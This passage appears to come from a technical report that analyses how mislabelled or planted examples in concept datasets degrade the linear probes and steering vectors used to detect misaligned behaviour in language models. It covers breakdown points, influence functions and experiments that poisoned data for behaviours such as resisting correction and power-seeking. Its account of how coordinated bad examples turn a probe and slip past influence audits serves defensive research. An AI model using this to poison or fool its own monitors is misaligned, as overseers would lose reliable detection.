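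Replacing both members of a pair with unrelated text shrinks the vector less than swapping them does. The unrelated texts have about the same average in both classes, so their averages cancel in the subtraction and leave $(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the vector keeps 70% of its length, compared with 40% after swaps.

Anderson and colleagues measured this pattern in steering vectors. Random text shortened the vectors but barely changed their direction, while swapped labels shortened them much more and changed their direction even less. A shorter vector weakens steering, though the researchers note that retuning the steering strength could remove almost all of the damage. A probe's builder can get the same protection by resetting the threshold.

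### Coordinated examples turn the vector

Now suppose that someone replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of the positive examples and leaves the negatives alone. The replacements all lie at a distance $R$ from the negative mean, in a direction $u$ at right angles to $\delta$. They might represent some unrelated trait, such as rudeness. Measured from the negative mean, the genuine positives average $\delta$ and the replacements average $Ru$, so

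$$w = (1-\varepsilon)\,\delta + \varepsilon R\,u .$$

The two parts are at right angles, which gives the angle $\theta$ between the corrupted vector and the true direction:

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\varepsilon R}{(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

A few examples far away can do as much harm as many that are close.

Replacements at right angles can never turn the vector by a full 90° as long as some genuine positives remain. For that, the bad examples have to cancel the genuine ones, which they do most efficiently when they lie directly opposite, at $-R\,\delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$. The vector then disappears when $(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\delta\rVert = \varepsilon R$. If bad examples can lie no further than $R$ from the negative mean, the angular breakdown point is therefore

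$$\varepsilon_{90^\circ} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert + R}.$$

The share of the positive class that has to be bad is 25% if $R$ is three times the distance between the class means, and 10% if it is nine times. One bad example among 100 would be enough only if it lay 99 times as far from the negative mean as the genuine positives do. The outlier in the illustration by Zhao and colleagues was about 120 times as far. The limited length of activations therefore protects a probe, but how much depends on the ratio $R/\lVert\delta\rVert$, which varies with the model, the layer and the concept.

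In the experiments by Anderson and colleagues, examples of a second behaviour replaced whole pairs, so the corrupted vector was a mixture, $(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta + \varepsilon\,\delta'$, where $\delta'$ is the second behaviour's own vector. In one experiment, examples of resisting correction replaced some of the pairs for coordinating with other AIs. The cosine between the two behaviours' vectors was −0.67, so replacing 30% of the pairs would turn the mixture by 24° if the vectors were equally long. For coordination and power-seeking, with a cosine of 0.80, the same calculation gives 11°. The measured vectors turned towards the second behaviour, and the effects on steering were smaller and less consistent when the two behaviours were similar.

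Anderson and colleagues also added outliers directly to the set of activations to rotate the steering vector by chosen angles. Steering worsened gradually as the angle grew, though results varied widely between trials. They concluded that steering works within a cone of directions around the true one. A probe similarly tolerates small rotations, because it keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the true direction, which is still 0.95 at 18°.

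### A worked example

Take 100 positive and 100 negative examples in two dimensions. The negative mean is at $(0, 0)$ and the positive mean at $(1, 0)$, so $\lVert\delta\rVert = 1$. Both classes have bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each axis. Someone replaces ten positives with points around $(0, 3)$, so $R = 3$. The positive mean moves to

$$0.9\,(1, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 3) = (0.9,\ 0.3),$$

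and $\tan\theta = 0.3/0.9$, a tilt of 18°. With twenty replacements, the mean moves to $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the tilt is 37°.

Next, scale the weight vector to length 1 and score clean test cases with it. The negatives have an average score of 0 and the positives an average of $\cos\theta$. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, because the noise is the same in every direction. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one therefore has mean $\cos\theta$ and standard deviation $0.3\sqrt2$, which gives

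$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{0.3\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

To get 1% false alarms, the builder sets the threshold 2.326 standard deviations above the negative average, at $2.326 \times 0.3 = 0.698$. The detection rate is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\cos\theta - 0.698}{0.3}\right).$$

With ten replacements, $\cos\theta = 0.949$ and the fraction in brackets is 0.836, so the probe catches 80% of the positives.

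| Positives replaced | Tilt | $\cos\theta$ | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0° | 1.000 | 0.991 | 84% |
| 10 of 100 | 18° | 0.949 | 0.987 | 80% |
| 20 of 100 | 37° | 0.800 | 0.970 | 63% |

Twenty replacements lower the AUROC by only 0.021 but raise the share of missed cases from 16% to 37%. A builder who looked only at AUROC could easily mistake the corrupted probe for a good one.

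Twenty bad examples do more damage in the worst direction than at right angles, even at the same distance. The tilt is then 49°, the AUROC is 0.94 and the detection rate is 45%. If the builder needs to catch more than half of all cases, the detection breakdown point is therefore 20% of the positive class. At right angles, the same damage would take 26 replacements. The angular breakdown point in this example is 25%, and the classical one doesn't exist because the bad examples can't move beyond $R$.

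Swapping the labels of 20 random pairs leaves the detection rate at about 84% if the builder resets the threshold. If the builder instead keeps the clean probe's threshold and doesn't rescale the weights, all scores shrink to 60% of their former size and the detection rate falls to 29%. False alarms also almost disappear, which might look like an improvement.

These figures describe the average vector and ignore chance variation between samples. In two dimensions, that variation typically tilts the clean vector by only 2° or 3°, but each extra dimension adds to the tilt. Suppose activations have 3,584 entries, as in Qwen2.5-7B, with independent noise of 0.2 on each. With 100 clean pairs, chance variation alone tilts the vector by about 59°, and the probe detects 59% of positives. Swapping 20% of the pairs doesn't change the amount of noise in the vector but shrinks $\delta$ to 60% of its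 length, so the detection rate drops to 26%.

With 1,000 pairs, the same share of swaps lowers the detection rate only from 98% to 92%. A larger dataset can undo most of the damage from random label errors, but it doesn't change the tilt caused by coordinated examples. These percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how any particular probe will behave, because noise in real activations is neither independent nor equally strong in every direction.

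### Logistic regression fails differently

Croux and colleagues proved that adding outliers to a dataset can drive the weights of an unpenalized logistic regression to zero, so that the model gives every case the same probability. Two outliers for each input variable are always enough. Added outliers can never push the weights to infinity, although they can in ordinary linear regression.

Two examples at the same distant point with opposite labels show why. Any sizeable weight in that direction puts one of them far on the wrong side of the boundary, where the loss is enormous, so minimizing the loss makes the weight tiny. Adding such a pair for each input shrinks every weight.

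In practice, fewer bad examples may be enough. Croux and colleagues added one outlier to a medical dataset with 39 observations and two inputs. As they moved it further away on the wrong side, the weights, originally 5.2 and 4.6, fell towards zero, and accuracy approached 50%. They warn that this failure is harder to notice than exploding weights, because the standard errors don't grow very large too.

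Their theorem assumes that the two classes overlap, meaning that no boundary separates them perfectly. With a few hundred examples and several thousand inputs, such a boundary usually exists. Even if the classes did overlap, two outliers per input would mean 7,168 bad examples for Qwen2.5-7B, many times the size of a typical concept dataset. The result is more relevant to probes that use a handful of features, or to datasets with many more examples than inputs.

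Most probes use a penalty, which limits the weights directly. If all weights and the constant are zero, each example has a loss of $\log 2$, so the total is $n\log 2$. The best fit can't have a higher total than this, and its penalty is part of its total. Therefore

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 \le n\log 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert w\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2n\log 2}{\lambda}},$$

whatever the examples are. Dong and Guo (2020), in *Breakdown point of penalized logistic regression*, use this argument to show that the weights remain bounded even when there are more inputs than examples. They also prove that replacing two examples per input is enough to drive the weights to zero, which again is more than most concept datasets contain.

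A limit on the length of the weight vector does nothing to keep it pointing the right way. With unrestricted inputs, Zhao and colleagues proved that the angular breakdown point of logistic regression is $1/n$, with or without a penalty. Their result for inputs of limited length is more encouraging and covers a penalised linear probe on real activations. The number of bad examples needed for a 90° turn is then at least

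$$\frac{n\,g}{4G}.$$

Here $g$ is how much the lowest achievable average loss on the clean data, penalty included, would rise if the vector had to point at least 90° away from the true direction. $G$ is the largest loss a single example can cause. The number of bad examples tolerated grows in proportion to the dataset, so the tolerated share doesn't shrink towards zero as it does with unrestricted inputs. But $G$ is larger when activations are longer or the penalty is weaker, so a builder who weakens the penalty to fit the training data more closely may lower this guarantee.

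## How much one example matters: influence functions

The breakdown point describes the worst someone could do with a given number of bad examples, while the influence function measures how fast the estimate changes when one example in an existing dataset gets slightly more weight. Hampel developed this idea too, in the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into machine learning as a way to trace a prediction back to the training examples responsible for it.

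Let every example start with a weight of 1, and add a small amount $t$ to the weight of example $j$. The influence of $j$ on an estimate $\hat\theta$ is

$$I_j = \frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}.$$

Deleting the example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimate should change by about $-I_j$. A builder can therefore approximate the effect of deleting each example without refitting the probe.

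### Influence on a difference of means

With extra weight $t$ on positive example $j$, the mean of the positive class is $(\sum_i x_i + t\,x_j)/(n_+ + t)$. Its derivative at $t=0$ is

$$I_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_+}{n_+},$$

where $\mu_+$ is now the average of the positives in the dataset. The influence is the example's offset from its class mean, divided by the size of the class. For a negative example the sign is reversed.

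An example at its class mean has no influence. A typical deceptive reply among 150 honest ones is offset from their mean by about $\delta$, the difference between the class means, so its only effect is to shorten the probe's vector by about 0.7%.

The exact change from deleting a positive example is $-(x_j - \mu_+)/(n_+ - 1)$. With 150 positive examples, the approximation is off by less than 1%, but with three, the true change is 1.5 times the predicted change.

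### Influence on logistic regression

For penalised logistic regression, treat the constant $b$ as one more weight, attached to an input that always equals 1 and penalised like the others. Write $\ell_j$ for the loss of example $j$. At the best fit, the gradient of the total objective is zero. Extra weight on example $j$ adds $t\,\nabla \ell_j$ to this gradient, and the weights have to move by some $\Delta$ to bring it back to zero. For small $t$,

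$$H\Delta + t\,\nabla \ell_j = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad I_j = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j .$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix that records how sharply the objective curves in each direction. Filling in the logistic loss gives

$$I_j = s_j\, y_j\, H^{-1} x_j, \qquad H = \sum_i s_i(1-s_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top} + \lambda \mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix and $s_j = 1/(1+e^{\,y_j\, w\cdot x_j})$ is the probability that the fitted probe gives to the opposite of the example's label.

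The factor $s_j$ measures how badly the label fits, from near 0 for an example well on the correct side of the boundary to near 1 for one far on the wrong side. The activation $x_j$ sets the direction of the pull, and a longer activation pulls harder. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training examples. One more example changes the weights little in directions where those examples vary a lot, because moving the weights there would worsen their fit. Only the penalty $\lambda$ resists changes in directions where they don't vary. In Qwen2.5-7B, 300 examples cover at most 300 of the 3,584 dimensions, so they offer no resistance to a new example that points into the remaining ones.

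Koh and Liang also used influence to explain a model's errors. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which ones would be readmitted to hospital, after removing all but four of the children, who then made up about 0.02% of the data. Three of the four had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many children in the test set. The weights alone didn't show why, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they ranked the training examples by their influence on one misjudged child, the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

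### A limit on what $k$ examples can do

The influence function describes the effect of small changes in an example's weight. A penalty also lets us bound the effect of large changes. Suppose every activation, including the constant input, has length at most $R$, and someone alters $k$ of the $n$ examples arbitrarily. This removes $k$ loss terms from the objective and adds $k$ others. The gradient of each logistic loss term has length at most $R$, so the gradient of the objective changes by at most $2kR$ at any point.

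The penalty makes the objective curve upwards at a rate of at least $\lambda$ in every direction. At a distance $D$ from the clean solution, the gradient of the clean objective is therefore at least $\lambda D$ long. At the corrupted solution the two gradients have to cancel, which is possible only if $\lambda D \le 2kR$. Hence

$$\lVert w' - w \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2kR}{\lambda} \;=\; \frac{2kR}{\bar\lambda\, n}.$$

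Here $\bar\lambda = \lambda/n$ is the penalty when the objective uses the average loss instead of the total. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) proves the case where one example is altered and activation vectors have length at most 1. The paper is about preventing a published classifier from revealing any one person's data, which requires the same limit on how much one person's data can change the classifier.

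Collecting more good examples lowers the bound on the harm that $k$ bad ones can do if the builder keeps $\bar\lambda$ fixed, but not if the builder keeps $\lambda$ fixed.

Suppose the activations are scaled so that $R = 1$ and someone alters 3 of 300 examples. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights move by at most 6, while the earlier limit on their length, $\sqrt{2n\log 2/\lambda}$, is about 20. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the bound on the movement is 600 and the limit on the length is about 204, so the bound on the movement is useless.

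Raising $\lambda$ makes the bound as small as the builder likes, but it shrinks the weights too. At the best fit, the penalty balances the pulls of the examples:

$$\lambda w = \sum_i s_i\, y_i\, x_i .$$

Under a very strong penalty, $w$ is close to zero and every $s_i$ is close to one half. With equally large classes, the right-hand side is then about $n\delta/4$, so the probe points along the difference of means and has a length of $n\lVert\delta\rVert/4\lambda$. The bound on the movement also falls in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and the ratio between them no longer depends on the penalty:

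$$\frac{2kR/\lambda}{n\lVert\delta\rVert/4\lambda} = \frac{8kR}{n\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

This ratio limits the sine of the angle the vector can turn. If $R$ is three times $\lVert\delta\rVert$ and three of 300 examples are bad, the vector turns by at most 14°, and increasing $\lambda$ further will not reduce the turn.

A strong penalty also reduces accuracy, because it pushes the probe toward the difference of means, which ignores how noisy each direction is. A weaker penalty lets the fit use differences that are small but consistent across the training examples. However, a bad example can also move the probe most easily along these consistent directions. A builder who tunes $\lambda$ only for accuracy on data from the same source may therefore choose a value that leaves the probe vulnerable to poisoning.

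### Why small datasets fit false labels

When a dataset has fewer examples than dimensions, correctly labelled examples don't stop a linear probe from also fitting mislabelled ones. Take $n$ activations with $d$ entries each, where $n \le d$, and suppose that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any choice of labels $y_i$, some weight vector $w$ solves all the equations $w\cdot x_i = y_i$. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B can therefore separate 300 such activations under all $2^{300}$ labellings, so perfect accuracy on the training set is no evidence that its labels are right. A classical formula credited to Schläfli and Cover shows that half of all labellings are still separable when there are twice as many examples as dimensions, which would be 7,168 examples for this model.

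During training, a classifier fits some labels sooner than others. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved this for a linear classifier trained step by step without a penalty on two bell-shaped clusters, with somewhat fewer dimensions than examples and some of the labels replaced at random. At first, every example affects the weights about equally. Most labels are correct, so the weights move in roughly the right direction, and the classifier gets better at predicting the true labels even of mislabeled examples. As it fits the correctly labeled examples, their effect on the weights shrinks and that of the mislabeled ones grows. Eventually, the classifier reproduces every false label. Stopping early therefore works similarly to a strong penalty.

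A false label is hard to detect by its influence once the probe has fitted it. Suppose a mislabelled example has an activation of length 10 in a direction that no other example shares. The weight $u$ in that direction then depends only on this example and the penalty, and minimises $\log(1+e^{-10u}) + \lambda u^2/2$. Deleting the example would return $u$ to zero, so the example's true effect on the weight is $u$ itself. The table compares this effect with the influence function's prediction.

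| Penalty $\lambda$ | Probability the probe gives to the false label | Share of the true effect that the influence function predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 81% |
| 1 | 97% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 12% |

With a weak penalty, the probe fits the false label almost perfectly, so $s_j$ drops close to zero and the example appears to matter very little.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found the same pattern in real data. They fitted logistic regressions to frozen features of images, emails and sounds, deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and compared the predicted effects with those of refitting. The influence function usually predicted too small an effect. It became accurate when examples greatly outnumbered dimensions or when the penalty was strong. Their correction divides $I_j$ by $1-h_j$, where

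$$h_j = s_j(1-s_j)\,x_j^{\top}H^{-1}x_j$$

is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the example determines its own fit. In the calculation above, this correction gives exactly the right answer. It also came much closer than the plain influence function when the researchers planted a mislabelled picture, such as a car labelled as a truck, and predicted the effect of deleting it. Rubinstein and Hopkins nevertheless don't expect it to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

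A false label that the probe has fitted in a private direction does little harm if that direction never comes up in use. The danger is greater when someone targets a particular case. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, fitting only the last layer of a frozen network, which is the same kind of problem as training a probe. The classifier had 2,048 input features, more than it had training examples, and got 591 of 600 test images right. For 57% of those 591, altering one training image too slightly for a person to see reversed the answer. Altering two images reversed 77%, and altering ten reversed all but one. Koh and Liang chose the alterations separately for each target, so these figures don't mean that one bad image ruins the whole classifier. They also didn't test the attack on text, where changes can't be arbitrarily small.

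### Rare positives and their copies

Misaligned behaviour may be so rare that a builder has only a few confirmed examples and thousands of harmless ones (negatives). Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether the extra negatives help in a 2025 FAR.AI study. They trained probes to recognise spam emails using 1,750 negatives, and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B using 340. They compared both with probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and also tested the email probes on spam text messages. The table shows the average change from using all the negatives for the five best kinds of probe.

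| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Detection rate at 1% false alarms, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Detection rate at 1% false alarms, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest, and the benefit did not clearly carry over to a different kind of message. The noise in a difference-of-means vector suggests why the gains are modest. If both classes are equally noisy, its variance is proportional to $1/n_+ + 1/n_-$. This is 0.67 with three examples of each class and 0.33 with three positives and 1,750 negatives. Even unlimited negatives would remove at most half the variance, because the rest comes from the positives.

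Adding negatives does not dilute a bad positive, which still makes up a third of a class of three. Tyagi and Heimersheim used the usual remedy for unequal classes in logistic regression, weighting the loss so that both classes counted equally in total. With 3 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive then counts as much as about 583 negatives. The bound on how far the probe's weights can move is proportional to the altered example's weight in the loss, so it is loosest for the examples that are hardest to replace.

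Builders can also enlarge a tiny positive class by having a language model imitate its examples. Doubling the positives in this way raised the average AUROC of the five best spam probes by 0.026 and their detection rate by 10.4 points. People who read the generated emails found that some were very similar to each other. Probes that compare a new activation with the average activation of each class got much worse when the training data included many imitations. The researchers suggest that repetitive examples may have shifted the class average.

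Suppose one of three positives is bad. If the language model writes nine new versions of each, ten of the resulting 30 positives are bad. The share is still a third, and if the new versions are close copies, the class mean hardly moves. But if the model writes nine new versions of only the bad example, ten of the resulting twelve positives are bad, or 83%. Copying could be uneven because Tyagi and Heimersheim gave their generator all the existing positives together and didn't fix how often it imitated each one.

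In logistic regression, including $c$ identical copies of an example has the same effect as multiplying its loss by $c$. Without class weighting, and with $\lambda$ fixed, a bad example that appears $c$ times can therefore move the probe's weights by up to $2cR/\lambda$. Copying also makes the bad example harder to find, because deleting one copy leaves the others in place.

### Small sets that decide a result

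Since several bad examples can work together, a builder needs to know the effect of deleting a group. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) presents a method for finding the small group whose removal changes a study's conclusion most. Trying every group is rarely practical. Even a dataset of 400 observations has more than a billion possible groups of four, and testing them all at one second each would take over 33 years.

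The method starts with a number the analyst cares about and calculates how it changes with the weight of each observation. It then sorts the observations by this influence and adds up the largest effects in the unwanted direction. The analyst deletes those observations and repeats the analysis once. If the conclusion changes, this proves that removing a group of that size can change it, but if it doesn't, removing some other group still might.

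Broderick and colleagues applied this to published economic research. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated average effect on profits. Removing less than 1% of the data changed several other results, while some held after the removal of 5% or even 10%. Results were fragile when the effect was small compared with the noise in the data, even without extreme outliers or a wrong statistical model, and collecting more data of the same kind did not make them less fragile.

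For a probe, one could track the gap between the average scores of known deceptive and known harmless cases, divided by the length of the weight vector. The detection rate is less suitable because it changes in jumps, and influence functions need a quantity that changes smoothly. A small concept dataset also makes exact checks practical. Deleting each of 300 examples in turn takes 300 refits. Deleting every group of three takes about 4.5 million refits, or about half a day at a hundredth of a second per fit. Groups of ten are infeasible because there are more than $10^{18}$ combinations.

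Such a search shows how much the probe depends on its existing examples. An attacker who can replace examples has more freedom, and the breakdown point is the right measure for that case.

### Examples that mask one another

Adding up single influences can miss the group that matters most. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved this for ordinary linear regression. One cause is the missing correction for leverage, which can rank an extreme example too low. But even exact single effects can mislead. If a dataset contains $c$ identical copies of an example with leverage $h$, deleting them all changes a prediction by

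$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times as much as deleting one of them. This is always more than $c$, and it has no upper limit as $ch$ approaches 1. The same formula holds for a class mean if $h = 1/n_+$. With ten copies of a bad example among 30 positives, deleting all ten moves the mean 14.5 times as far as deleting one. Ten separate deletions would suggest a total effect about a third too small.

The effects of deleting examples can also cancel. Deleting either of two examples may raise a prediction, yet deleting both may raise it less than deleting just one of them. If those two have the highest scores, choosing both gives a worse result than choosing one.

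*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) describes two tests in which influence rankings failed to isolate outliers that were easy to see on a plot. The first fitted a straight line to 1,000 points with a downward slope and one very distant outlier. The outlier pulled the line so close to itself that the slope became positive and the outlier's own error almost vanished. Its influence score therefore fell close to zero, and an ordinary point ranked first instead. In the second test, ten distant points among 1,010 changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Even the exact effect of deleting each point separately was a poor guide. The ten top-ranked points included both distant and ordinary ones, and deleting them did not restore the downward slope.

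A better method is to delete the most influential example, refit, recalculate all the scores and repeat. This found all ten distant points in the second test. Hu and colleagues found that the groups it chose were more influential than those chosen by a single ranking, both in logistic regression and in a small neural network. It still fails if the first deletion is wrong, which can happen when a cluster of similar examples has more influence together than any single example. Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset that defeated the version that calculates the exact effect of removing each example. That version does fail on datasets built to defeat it, and someone who plants examples in a concept dataset can build one.

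Any ranking also depends on which effect the builder measures. If the builder ranks examples by their effect on ordinary lies, an example that makes the probe miss hidden cancellation fees may rank near the bottom. Some measures produce no ranking. Hu and colleagues note that the squared distance between the old and new weights gives every example a score of zero, because the slope of that distance is zero at the current fit.

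Influence rankings work best for finding a few isolated errors, provided that the builder has a clean test case that the probe gets wrong. They work much less well when a judge has mislabelled a third of one kind of reply, because each error then looks like its neighbours. They also can't rank examples that someone has deleted. A high score doesn't prove that an example is bad. In a class of three positives, all three may rank highest, and a person still has to read them to find out which, if any, are bad.

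## Experiments on corrupted concept data

The formulas for breakdown points and influence predict how corruption should change a probe, but few researchers have tested such predictions on language models. In the most extensive tests, published in March 2026, Anderson and colleagues corrupted the training data of steering vectors in measured amounts. Their vectors are differences of means, which could also be used as a probe's weights.

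The experiments used three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. Evaluation datasets from Anthropic covered six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, trying to survive and resisting correction. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, but only one showed the behaviour. The researchers computed the vectors from 800 pairs and kept the other 200 for testing.

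For each model and behaviour, the experiments used a layer that earlier work had found effective and a steering strength that worked well with clean data. Both stayed fixed as up to 320 of the 800 training pairs (40%) were corrupted. The main score measures how strongly the steered model favours the answer that shows the behaviour over the one that doesn't. Every experiment was run three times, each with a different random choice of pairs to corrupt.

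### Random text and swapped labels

The mildest corruption replaced both answers in a pair with random strings of typical answer length. For most models and behaviours, this had little effect on steering, even when 40% of pairs were corrupted. Swapping the two labels in a pair did more damage. For most behaviours, steering became clearly worse once more than about 20% of pairs were swapped.

Random text and swapped labels both mainly shorten the vector, which can account for both results. Swaps shorten it at twice the rate, so random text in 40% of the pairs or swapped labels in 20% should leave it with 60% of its length. Swapping the labels in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs should multiply the length by $1-2\varepsilon$, which falls to 0.2 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

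The formula predicts that the length shrinks steadily as label errors increase, with a fifth already gone when 10% of the labels are wrong. It therefore gives no reason to treat 20% as a limit below which errors are harmless. The researchers had picked the largest steering strength at which more steering still increased the behaviour, so any shortening should weaken the effect a little. At about 20%, the loss probably just becomes large enough to distinguish from the variation between runs.

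They also repeated the label swaps with 8,068 training pairs, ten times as many. The results varied less from run to run, but the damage was about the same. This fits the formula, in which only the share of bad pairs matters.

### Examples of another behaviour

The third kind of corruption replaced some of one behaviour's pairs with pairs for another. Anderson and colleagues tried each of the six behaviours with each of the other five. The results depended on what they call the correlation, which is the cosine between the two behaviours' clean vectors.

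Coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction have a correlation of −0.67, so their vectors point in roughly opposite directions. When pairs about resisting correction replaced some of the coordination pairs, the coordination vector became worse at inducing coordination. In Llama, the vector also made the model more inclined to resist correction. The same happened when pairs about seeking power replaced pairs about resisting correction; these two concepts have a correlation of −0.57.

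The effects were smaller and less consistent for similar behaviours, such as coordination and power-seeking, which have a correlation of 0.80. In several cases, the corrupted vector was better at inducing the intended behaviour. The researchers suspect that examples of a related concept sometimes help the vector generalise. Even in those cases, the vector also moved the model towards the second behaviour.

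The mixture formula $(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta + \varepsilon\,\delta'$ shows why opposed behaviours interfere more with steering. The table applies it to a dataset in which 30% of the pairs are bad, assuming that the two behaviours' vectors are equally long. The middle column shows how much of the clean vector's length remains along the intended direction. The nearly unrelated behaviours, preferring immediate rewards and seeking power, have a correlation of −0.12. All the figures are calculated, not measured.

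| Corruption in 30% of the pairs | Length left along the intended direction | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 70% | 0° |
| Swapped labels | 40% | 0° |
| Opposed behaviour (−0.67) | 50% | 24° |
| Nearly unrelated behaviour (−0.12) | 66% | 24° |
| Similar behaviour (0.80) | 94% | 11° |

Corrupting the concept data with an opposed behaviour rotates the vector no further than an unrelated behaviour does, but it also cancels part of the intended direction, much as a swapped label would. A similar behaviour hardly weakens the vector. This corruption is difficult to notice because the vector still does what its builder wanted.

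The two larger models mostly gave the same results as Llama. In a minority of cases, including some with opposed behaviours, the bad examples weakened the intended steering without introducing the second behaviour. Anderson and colleagues suggest that models differ in which directions can steer them. In a repeat with opposed behaviours and 8,068 pairs, the damage was again about as large as with the smaller dataset. One robust estimator reduced it, but most of the others barely helped.

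Two other, noisier measures supported the main results: the share of test questions on which the model chose the answer showing the behaviour, and a language model's ratings of free-text answers from 0 to 10. The researchers also gave steered models 100 general-knowledge questions from the TinyMMLU benchmark. Corrupting the vector hardly changed their scores on these questions, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the problem.

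A quick check of the intended behaviour may not reveal corrupted training data. Steering still worked fairly well when up to 10% to 20% of the data was bad, whatever the type of corruption, and the researchers warn that an added behaviour may therefore go unnoticed. In June 2026, another group found that subtle edits to a steering dataset could give the resulting vector a harmful side effect while preserving its intended effect on ordinary prompts.

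### Concept vectors for image classifiers

Researchers attacked concept datasets several years before these steering experiments, in work on explaining image classifiers. To find out whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, for example, someone can train a linear probe on the classifier's activations to separate pictures of stripes from other pictures. They then check whether moving a zebra picture's activation along the probe's vector would raise the classifier's confidence in the label "zebra".

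Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that small changes to the concept pictures could reverse the conclusion. They altered each pixel by at most about 3% of its brightness range and did not change the classifier. The altered pictures made stripes appear unimportant for recognising zebras, and made pictures of corgis and dumbbells appear important for recognising honeycombs.

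The size of the effect depended on the concept, the class and the layer. For the concept "scaly" and the class "green snake", the importance score fell only slightly at one layer and much further at another. Some changes also carried over to other networks. Pictures altered for one network hid the importance of stripes in two others, one with a very different design, so an attacker may not need access to the exact model.

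These conditions favour the attacker more than a typical text dataset would. Brown and Kvinge altered all 40 positive examples in a concept set. They also used pictures, which can be changed in ways that people overlook, whereas a close reader can see any change to a text. The labels were still correct after the attack, so an audit that checked only for wrong labels would have missed the altered pictures.

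The other class matters just as much. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that people choose the non-concept examples rather arbitrarily, although the vector can depend on them strongly. For a difference of means, they give the vector's average and its covariance, which describes how it varies from one random sample to another:

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(w) = \frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-}.$$

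$\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariances of the activations in the two classes. Collecting more examples shrinks the covariance of $w$ towards zero but does not change its mean. If an unsuitable choice of negative examples shifts their mean by $\Delta$, $w$ shifts by $-\Delta$, however many examples there are. A builder who contrasts deceptive business emails with honest casual chat will therefore get a vector that points partly towards business emails.

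Schnoor and colleagues also showed that someone who can manipulate the vector directly in activation space can raise or lower the importance scores for chosen classes. They present this as a worst case and leave a general study of robustness to future work, so we can't infer from this result how much a realistic choice of pictures could change the scores.

In a steering experiment from October 2026, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compares two datasets of equal size for each of ten concepts. One keeps the natural mix of five topic groups, and the other takes about 90% of its examples from a single group. With a standard method based on averages, the steering score fell from 0.565 on the balanced data to 0.306 on the skewed data. The cosine between the skewed vector and the topic's own direction reached 0.849, so the vector mostly represented the topic. Removing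 that single direction, using the true topic labels, raised the score to 0.583, which is strong evidence that the vector's shift towards the topic had caused the drop.

### From steering to monitoring

A shorter vector weakens steering unless someone raises the steering strength, but it doesn't change how a probe ranks texts, so resetting the threshold restores the detection rate. Schnoor and colleagues give an example with two published ways to compute a concept vector. When the classes are equally large, one method gives the same vector as the other at exactly half the length, and the two classify equally accurately with suitable thresholds.

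Label swaps therefore did more damage in the steering experiments than they would do to a difference-of-means probe trained on the same 800 pairs. With much smaller datasets, resetting the threshold isn't enough, as the earlier calculation with 100 pairs showed. The steering experiments used 800 or 8,068 pairs, so they provide little evidence about this risk. They also didn't include logistic regression, which can fit individual false labels when examples are scarce and may learn a different direction even if the errors are random.

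Rotating the vector harms both steering and monitoring, and a new threshold cannot undo the rotation. In the two-dimensional example with a clean detection rate of 84%, a rotation of 11° would reduce the rate to 83%, and one of 24° would reduce it to 76%. By this measure, an opposed behaviour and an unrelated one are equally bad for a probe, although the opposed one is worse for steering.

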